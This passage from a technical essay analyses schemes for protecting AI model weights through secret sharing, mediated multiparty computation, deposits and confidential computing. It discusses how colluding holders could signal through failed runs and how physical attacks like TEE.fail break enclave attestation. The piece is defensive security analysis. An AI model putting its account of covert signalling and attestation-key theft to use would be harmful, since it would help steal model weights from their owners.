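For this reason, Ciampi and colleagues prove that their protocol is collusion-preserving only if no party aborts. A party aborts if it stops sending messages or sends one that makes the honest parties stop. The proof also requires at least one honest party. Alwen and colleagues had shown that a resource for all tasks must isolate the parties, which broadcast doesn't do. The new theorem is compatible with that result because it assumes nobody misuses the channel.

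Players can also signal by aborting, as in the mediated protocols. For example, over several hands, a player could quit in the first hand if they have no ace, and in the second if they have no king.

After an abort, the parties still have the ordinary guarantees of MPC, so the honest parties' inputs stay private. Anyone who reads the broadcast, even an outsider, can also identify who caused the abort, which would be impossible with a dishonest mediator. Each signature identifies the party whose token made it, and the broadcast channel always delivers, so a missing message is the sender's fault.

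Identifying the culprit may do little to protect model weights. A holder whose share comes from a 16-byte seed could encrypt the seed for an accomplice and broadcast it in a single invalid message. The other holders would know who sent it, but they couldn't undo the leak.

### Deposits that make aborting unprofitable

Ciampi and colleagues respond by making the culprit pay. They assume that the attacker wants to make a profit, which is less cautious than the usual assumption that an attacker may do anything. In simplified form, the attacker's expected profit is

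γ · Pr[colluding message] − p · Pr[identified abort],

where γ is the gain from a colluding message and p is the penalty for an abort. Any colluding message also causes an abort, so if p is larger than γ, the attacker does best by following the protocol.

In the main scheme, every party pays a deposit before the protocol runs. The parties get their deposits back only if all of them agree afterwards to release the money, and an honest party refuses if it has seen an abort. Two colluders who stood to gain $1 million would together lose two deposits, so each deposit would have to be more than $500,000 to deter them.

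The honest parties also lose their deposits. Lu points out that the honest parties would be better off ignoring the abort and taking their money back, and the threat of losing deposits would not deter colluders who expected this.

Lu therefore describes another scheme, in which only the identified culprit loses the deposit. Each deposit must then exceed the whole gain of $1 million, because a single party can send the message for the group. The mechanism that holds the money must also receive every protocol message to determine who misbehaved. A blockchain could do this in principle, but the parties would then run the protocol over it and could use it to collude. Blockchains also can't guarantee that a message will appear in the round in which the sender posted it. Lu leaves open how to build such a mechanism.

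Neither scheme punishes collusion outside the protocol. Two holders of weight shares can get their deposits back by sending only correct messages, and still compare shares by telephone. Lu acknowledges that collusion is unavoidable if players can make private phone calls. A deposit might even encourage holders to collude by telephone, since colluding on the broadcast channel would cost them money.

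### When the tokens' secrets leak

All the tokens in the simple protocol can compute the same encryption key. If the manufacturer leaks the tokens' secrets, anyone who obtains them can decrypt every input, so the protocol loses even the ordinary guarantees of MPC.

Lu's second protocol prevents this. The tokens run an ordinary MPC protocol on behalf of their owners, and the randomness for each owner's messages comes from two strings, one supplied by the token and one by the owner. The token combines them bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever they differ. If the token's string is 0110 and the owner's is 1011, the result is 1101. The owner can't predict or influence this result without knowing the token's string. If the token's string leaks, an honest owner's string still keeps the result secret.

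The honest parties' inputs stay private even if every token's secrets leak and the dishonest parties reprogram their own tokens. The honest parties can still identify whoever causes an abort if the underlying MPC protocol allows it.

An honest party's own token might also be malicious. For this case, Lu sketches a slower version in which the owner and the token run a secure two-party computation, so the token never learns the owner's input. A malicious token can still fail to respond, and the other parties can't tell whether the token or its owner is responsible.

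As with a dishonest mediator, this fallback doesn't protect a model from an authorised set of dishonest holders.

### The holder still knows the share

In both of Lu's protocols, a party passes its input unencrypted to its token. The token hides keys and random numbers from its owner but can't hide the input, because the owner already knows it. This isn't a problem in an auction, where bidders have to know their own bids.

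When weights are secret-shared, each holder's input is its share. Even if the tokens work perfectly, A can give its share to B outside the protocol. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the same theft is possible in the ideal world.

Trusted hardware therefore has two separate tasks, preventing hidden messages and keeping a share secret from the organisation that stores it. Ciampi and colleagues' tokens perform only the first. The owner of a model could in principle load each share directly into a sealed device without showing it to the holder. But the device would have to store terabytes and do its part of the model's arithmetic, so it would be a complete server, probably with graphics processors.

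### Confidential computing

Chip manufacturers sell servers that are meant to protect data from whoever runs them, which they call confidential computing. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, and encrypts the memory it uses, so an administrator who inspects this memory sees only encrypted data. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, current products aim to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs even from an attacker who fully controls the system's software, and people have already used them to train proprietary AI models.

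Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia first shipped the H100, a GPU with such protection, in 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

Encrypted memory isn't enough, because the owner also has to know which program will receive the share. The protected environment can therefore produce an attestation, which Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes as signed evidence that it ran the code the customer wanted. An owner could use attestation to deliver a share in four steps:

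1. The owner encrypts the share, sends it to the holder and keeps the decryption key.
2. The holder starts the program that the owner has approved. Inside the protected area, the program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor then signs a fingerprint of the program and the new public key, using an attestation key that belongs to the chip.
3. The owner checks that the manufacturer has certified the attestation key and that the fingerprint matches the approved program.
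4. The owner encrypts the share's decryption key with the program's public key and sends it to the holder. Only the approved program can decrypt it and load the share.

If the program uses a GPU, it must also get an attestation from the GPU before sending it any part of the share. If the holder adds a line that saves the share to an ordinary disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the owner doesn't send the key.

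If all this works, the holder stores a share that it can't read. This removes a premise of the argument that no protocol can prevent the theft. The approved program also chooses its own random numbers, so the holder can't hide messages in them. The owner now has to trust the chip manufacturer, the approved program and the certificates.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection if the attacker has physical access to the server. The details in the table come from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and The Hacker News (2025) on TEE.fail. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

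| Attack | Protection broken | What the attackers gained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | An attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

A holder with a stolen attestation key can run any program without protection and sign a statement that the approved program is running securely. The signature passes the owner's check, so the owner sends the holder the key to the share. TEE.fail also shows that attestation keys stolen from processors can defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can then run AI workloads without any of the promised safeguards.

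The manufacturers do not treat these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, so Intel doesn't promise protection against them. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. In 2024, KU Leuven's researchers broke AMD's protection with an attack called BadRAM, which SecurityWeek says needed only $10 of equipment. The manufacturers fixed that problem in software, but KU Leuven argues that Battering RAM shows the underlying hardware is still exposed.

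The same attacks would weaken Ciampi and colleagues' protocol if its tokens ran on such processors. Lu gives SGX as an example of how real tokens could prove their identity. With a stolen attestation key, a dishonest party could sign any message as if a token had produced it. The other parties would accept the message as valid even if it carried hidden information, and nobody would lose a deposit. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM also lets an attacker replay old contents of encrypted memory. If the list of used session numbers were in that memory, a party could restore an older copy of the list and run the same session again with another input.

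### When the suspect owns the server

The manufacturers' position is reasonable if the main danger is a remote hacker, who might take over a server's operating system but can't attach equipment to its memory. However, The Hacker News notes that customers also use confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider, which has the machines in its own buildings.

A colluding holder has the same access. It can open its own server and take as long as it likes, and it employs the guards. According to the news coverage that Schneier quotes, TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the core of the operating system. The holder normally has this control. The equipment costs $1,000, which is almost nothing compared with the value of a leading model.

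The holder also needs to succeed only once. After the approved program has loaded the share, a holder that can read protected memory can copy the share and then restore the server to its normal state. The holder keeps the copy even if the manufacturer later fixes the vulnerability. The owner could accept attestations only from particular servers, but the holder can open those servers.

Dauterman and colleagues recommended that independent organisations use different hardware, so that a single flaw doesn't expose every share. TEE.fail makes this advice less useful for confidential computing, because it affects hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

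Confidential computing still makes collusion harder. A could otherwise read its share from an ordinary disk and send it to B. Instead, A and B must each first defeat the protection on their own servers, and if only A succeeds, its share alone is useless. An intruder who breaks into both holders' systems over the internet, or an administrator who has passwords but no physical access to the servers, faces a similar obstacle.

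Attackers don't always need physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which broke part of AMD's SEV-SNP in 2023 using only software, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing encrypted data. In February 2025, Google found a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, on AMD systems with SEV-SNP. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, and an owner can refuse to send keys to servers that haven't installed them.

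An update can't stop a holder from physically reaching its own machine. An owner could prevent this by sealing the servers and watching them with cameras, or by putting them in a building that the holder doesn't control. The building's guards would then have the physical access that these attacks require.

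## What a mediated design for model weights would have to enforce

Suppose an owner splits a model into additive shares held by A and B, and all traffic between them passes through a mediator. Customers send their prompts to the owner, who approves them and passes them on. As before, A stores 82, B stores 55 and the weight is 37. No one seems to have published a design of this kind, so its requirements are inferred here from the known attacks and the guarantees of mediated protocols.

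With two additive shares, reconstruction requires both holders, so the owner has to plan for both being dishonest. This rules out the 2005 envelope protocol, which relies on an honest player to supply random numbers that the cheats don't know and to stop the game if a message looks wrong. The token protocol by Ciampi and colleagues also needs an honest party. The owner could join either protocol as an honest third participant, but the accomplice would see an irregular message at least as soon as the owner did, and one message can carry a short secret.

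Mediated protocols don't have this weakness. As long as the mediator is honest, the 2009 protocol by Alwen and colleagues prevents A and B from exchanging their shares through its messages, even if both want to. An ordinary definition of security doesn't rule out that exchange, because no honest party has an input that could leak.

### Dealing the shares

Before the owner deals the shares, the weights exist in one piece, usually at the site where the owner trained the model. A thief who breaks in there can take the weights without help from anyone who holds a share. Sharing protects only the copy that serves customers, so the owner must also guard or destroy the original.

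*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, which could protect a model's weights by having the AI chips encrypt them during training. Researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside authorised environments until an oversight body or several parties acting jointly release the decryption key.

The owner then checks the attestation of the sealed device at each holder's site and loads that holder's share into it. Both shares must be full-length, because a holder could easily pass on a 16-byte seed.

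The owner should also give the mediator a commitment to each share. In the 2009 definition, a corrupt party may enter any input, even in the ideal world. If A entered 83 instead of 82, the weight would become 38. By changing many weights, A could alter the model's answers in a way an accomplice among the customers would recognise. A mediator that accepts only the shares the owner committed to can prevent this.

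### Storing them

A holder must not be able to read its share or copy it from the device, and current hardware can't guarantee this against someone with physical access. The mediator must also be the only route between the two devices. Each condition protects the weights if the other fails, because the holders can't combine their shares unless one of them can both read its share and get it to the other.

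The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows what it takes to isolate a single site. Rooms containing the weights have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and normally no windows. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power conditioning keeps outsiders from learning anything through the power line. Visitors enter through interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

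In this draft, the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the site. That makes sense for a company protecting its own model. In the two-holder design the holder is the suspect, so someone else would have to certify and guard its site.

The isolation must apply to the data, because nobody can stop the employees of A and B from meeting after work. Nothing that depends on a share may leave its device except through the mediator. This rule has to hold for as long as the shares are worth stealing.

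### Answering a prompt

The devices have to exchange messages to multiply weights by inputs, and the mediator can't simply re-randomise these messages as it would an ElGamal encryption. To multiply 37 by 2, for example, the devices use the mask a = 60, of which A has 21 and B has 39. A should send 82 − 21 = 61 and B should send 55 − 39 = 16. The sum, 77, is the masked difference that both need for the next step. Because B needs the exact sum, A's message contains no spare randomness for the mediator to replace.

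A can still use the message to signal B if it is dishonest. If A sends 5 instead of 61, the sum is 21 and the customer gets a wrong answer, but B can subtract its own 16 to recover the 5. In a real system with 64-bit numbers, two such messages could carry a 128-bit key.

The 2009 construction prevents this, because B receives only a commitment to A's message and never sees the sum.

The mediator reads all the messages of the inner protocol and must not be able to infer the weights from them. It therefore can't also be the dealer who prepares the masks, but the owner could prepare them.

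The inner protocol has three participants (A, B and the mediator) and must protect an honest holder from the other two. PUMA would not be suitable, because it withstands only one corrupt server out of three, and only if that server follows the protocol.

The owner can restrict the model to approved uses by signing each prompt, and the mediator then refuses to start a run without a valid signature. The holders' devices should check the signature too, or a dishonest mediator could get two honest holders to answer its own prompts.

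The owner also has to approve each computation as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data. They write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Even approved prompts can reveal part of a model. Long and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers stole the projection layers of language models with a limited number of ordinary queries. Neither secret sharing nor the mediator protects against this attack, because the attacker uses the model as any customer would.

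### Failed runs as signals

In the 2009 protocol, a party can communicate one bit per run by aborting or not. A busy service gives a holder many runs to choose from. If A makes 8 out of a million queries fail, the choice of which 8 can encode about 144 bits, enough to send a 128-bit key. An owner might easily dismiss eight failures in a million as ordinary faults.

The 2009 mediator hides an abort from the other parties until the end of a run. For model weights, it might be able to hide the abort completely, because the answer goes to the customer and B doesn't need to know whether the run succeeded. The mediator would report the failure only to the owner.

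The mediator would also have to run the queries on a fixed timetable. Otherwise A could signal by replying late, or B might notice the mediator repeating a failed query.

### Refreshing and deleting

In the refresh, A adds 30 to its share and B subtracts 30, modulo 100, so A's share changes from 82 to 12 and B's from 55 to 25. The two changes must cancel, so a holder who can see its own share before and after the refresh also knows the other's change. Each refresh would give A and B a long random string that only they know, which they could use as a key for hidden messages.

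This is closely related to what Alwen and colleagues call randomness pollution, where running a protocol leaves dishonest parties with correlated random numbers. The sealed devices can avoid the problem by generating the 30 jointly and never revealing it to the holders.

The mediator must not learn the 30 either. If it did, it could combine A's old share with B's new one: 82 + 25 + 30 = 137, which wraps to 37.

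Once both devices have new shares, they should delete the old ones. Only one deletion has to succeed. If B's device has erased the 55 and no copy exists, A's 82 fits every possible weight equally well, so A can do no harm by keeping it. However, the owner can't verify remotely that a holder who has broken into its device didn't copy the share before the device erased it.

The current pair remains valuable as long as the model does, so refreshing doesn't remove the need for isolation. When the owner retires the model, the devices must delete the last pair in the same way.

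### What each failure costs

The table assumes that the rest of the design works as described, and that the inner protocol withstands malicious parties.

| Who is dishonest | What they can do | What protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | Stop the service; read its own share if it breaks into its device | The other share |
| Both holders | Stop the service; reconstruct the weights if they break into both devices and find a route around the mediator | The devices, or the isolation if the devices fail |
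| Mediator | Stop the service; cut off a holder | Ordinary MPC security |
| Mediator and one holder | As above; also read that holder's share if its device fails | The other share, which the inner protocol hides |
| Mediator and both holders | Exchange anything; reconstruct the weights if they break into both devices | Only the devices |
| Hardware maker | Help holders to read their shares; read both shares itself if it built remote access into both devices | Only the isolation, if both devices come from this maker |

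Every dishonest party in the table can stop the service, because both additive shares are needed. The owner therefore needs a backup and must protect it too.

The hardware maker's failure is especially serious because it can affect both devices at once. Thiergart and colleagues address a similar risk in network encryption by requiring two encryptors in series on every link between sites, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. An owner could likewise buy A's and B's devices from different makers. This would help against a dishonest maker, but less against an attack such as TEE.fail, which worked on hardware from several manufacturers.

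### Why not let the mediator hold the weights?

If the owner trusts the mediator to keep two dishonest holders apart for years, the holders may seem unnecessary. The mediator could store the whole model in one secure building, and nobody would need to compute on shares.

Fallback security is the main reply to this objection. A mediator that held the weights could steal them without help. In the two-holder design, a dishonest mediator can't learn the weights from the traffic as long as one holder is honest. The owner relies on the mediator for isolation and keeping the service running, but not for secrecy.

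Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, and that a dishonest holder can always read its share.

- A single host steals the weights with a probability of 5%, or 1 in 20.
- Two holders who can communicate freely steal them with a probability of 1 in 400.
- If the mediator is their only link, all three must be dishonest, and the probability is 1 in 8,000.
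- If the two holders have a 50% chance of finding another link, it is about 1 in 760.

Most of the mediator's benefit disappears in the last case. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a large enough bribe or a determined government could compromise all three.

Fallback security stops helping once a dishonest mediator connects two dishonest holders, because ordinary MPC security doesn't protect the weights from an authorised set.

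The objection is harder to answer for physical security. The fallback proof covers a mediator that reads, changes or drops messages, but not one that can open the servers. Someone has to guard A's device against A and B's device against B. If the mediator guards both, its staff can attach equipment to them, and the mediator no longer needs the holders' help to steal the model.

The owner would therefore need a different guard for each site, and neither guard could work for the mediator. Five organisations would have to remain independent of one another. Operators of much simpler systems, which only add up statistics, have had trouble finding one independent partner.

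### A cost estimate

Neither the 2009 nor the 2012 paper reports an implementation, and no later implementation seems to exist. The 2009 construction is specific enough for a rough estimate, using a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. If the holders send 100 messages per layer, each token takes 8,000 messages, though the true number depends on the inner protocol.

For each message, the sender and the mediator run a secure two-party computation, and the mediator then broadcasts the result. With two holders, each broadcast takes four commitments, two signatures and two zero-knowledge proofs. One token takes 8,000 messages, so it requires 8,000 two-party computations, 32,000 commitments, 16,000 signatures and 16,000 proofs.

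The two-party computations are the main problem, because in each one the holder must enter its entire input again so that the computation can check it against the commitment. That input is the holder's share, which is at least 140 gigabytes. Over 8,000 messages, this adds up to about 1.1 petabytes.

Each computation also opens all the earlier messages. If the messages for one token total 20 gigabytes, roughly what the projections for PUMA and BumbleBee suggest, this adds 80 terabytes.

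A processor that checked 1 gigabyte per second without any protection would need two weeks per token. Secure computation slows language models down by a factor of at least about 1,000, and the same slowdown here would raise the time to at least about 38 years.

Engineers could improve on this a great deal by committing to each layer's share separately and keeping a short summary of the earlier messages, so that the computations read each share and each message only once per token. That would leave about 300 gigabytes per token, which would take three and a half days at the same speed. A 1,000-token answer would still take almost ten years. Parallel hardware would shorten these times, but the estimates exclude the model's own arithmetic, which the two-party computations would also have to perform.

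The owner could avoid most of this overhead by relying on the sealed devices. If each device runs an approved program that chooses its own random numbers, the holder can't hide anything in the messages, and the mediator only has to forward them. The overhead then falls to that of ordinary MPC, for which the fastest projection was 115 seconds per token.

But this saving removes a layer of protection, because a holder who breaks into its device can now put its share into the traffic, and the mediator would forward the share without detecting it. The traffic exceeds the size of the whole model after three to eight tokens, depending on the protocol.

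### One isolated host

The main alternative is to keep the whole model at one isolated site, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for the most valuable models. They want to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they hope to make such protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

In the draft, weight enclaves run only code that has passed tests and carries a valid signature, and nobody can write or try out code inside them. Important operations on the weights need two people's approval, which the draft suggests enforcing by splitting the secret needed for the operation between them.

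A single host is much faster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that confidential computing adds less than 7% overhead to running a model. If an unprotected model takes 50 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take less than a minute, compared with 32 hours at SIGMA's projected speed. According to the survey, the two approaches are hard to compare because they rely on different kinds of trust.

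The two designs are also difficult to combine. Two holders would have to exchange at least 18 gigabytes per token, but the draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves. If each share counted as model weights under the standard, the holders couldn't run the model.

Sharing does add protection when one organisation fails. The management of a single host could order both people in a two-person rule to cooperate, and a government could seize the host's building and everything inside. If two companies in different countries hold the shares, a corrupt manager or a seizure exposes only one share, which is useless alone. Each holder can also stop the model by refusing to take part.

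Sharing adds much less protection when both holders want to steal the model. The owner then depends on sealed hardware and isolation, which a single host needs too, and has to maintain them at two sites instead of one.

### Proposals for custody

Recent proposals mostly keep the weights whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few data centres and letting another party verify that they are secure against insiders. The aim is to be able to monitor every use of the model.

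*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks security measures using input from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth. The paper notes that confidential computing can let a company run its model on hardware it doesn't own while keeping control of the weights. It also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems.

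*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project in which allied states and companies would train a frontier model together. Participants would either use the model over the internet or, if security were good enough, receive the complete weights through a licensed organisation in each country. The second option adds a target in every country, because a thief needs only one copy. With secret sharing, a thief would have to breach several sites, but participants would lose the speed that is one reason for having local copies.

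The scheme by Long and colleagues, in which volunteers each run a few layers, comes closest to joint custody of a working model. It is meant to let the people who pay for training share the revenue, which would be impossible if any of them could take the model away. The scheme works only if most participants are honest, and Long and colleagues have tested it only in simulations on single machines. They also warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would hinder safety evaluations and help people who want to run harmful services. By contrast, either holder in the two-holder design could switch the model off.

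Several organisations can also share control over a model that runs in one place. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial of this by OpenMined, which develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic loaded a model and the institute loaded questions about biology into one secure enclave, where neither could see the other's data. The evaluation took less than two hours. The model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk.

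An owner could build on this by encrypting the weights, giving each holder a share of the decryption key, and running the model in a single isolated enclave. The holders would combine their shares only inside the enclave, when they agreed to start the model. Each holder could veto starting it, and the model would run at nearly full speed. But once it was running, the enclave would contain the complete weights, and anyone who broke into it could get them without the holders' cooperation.
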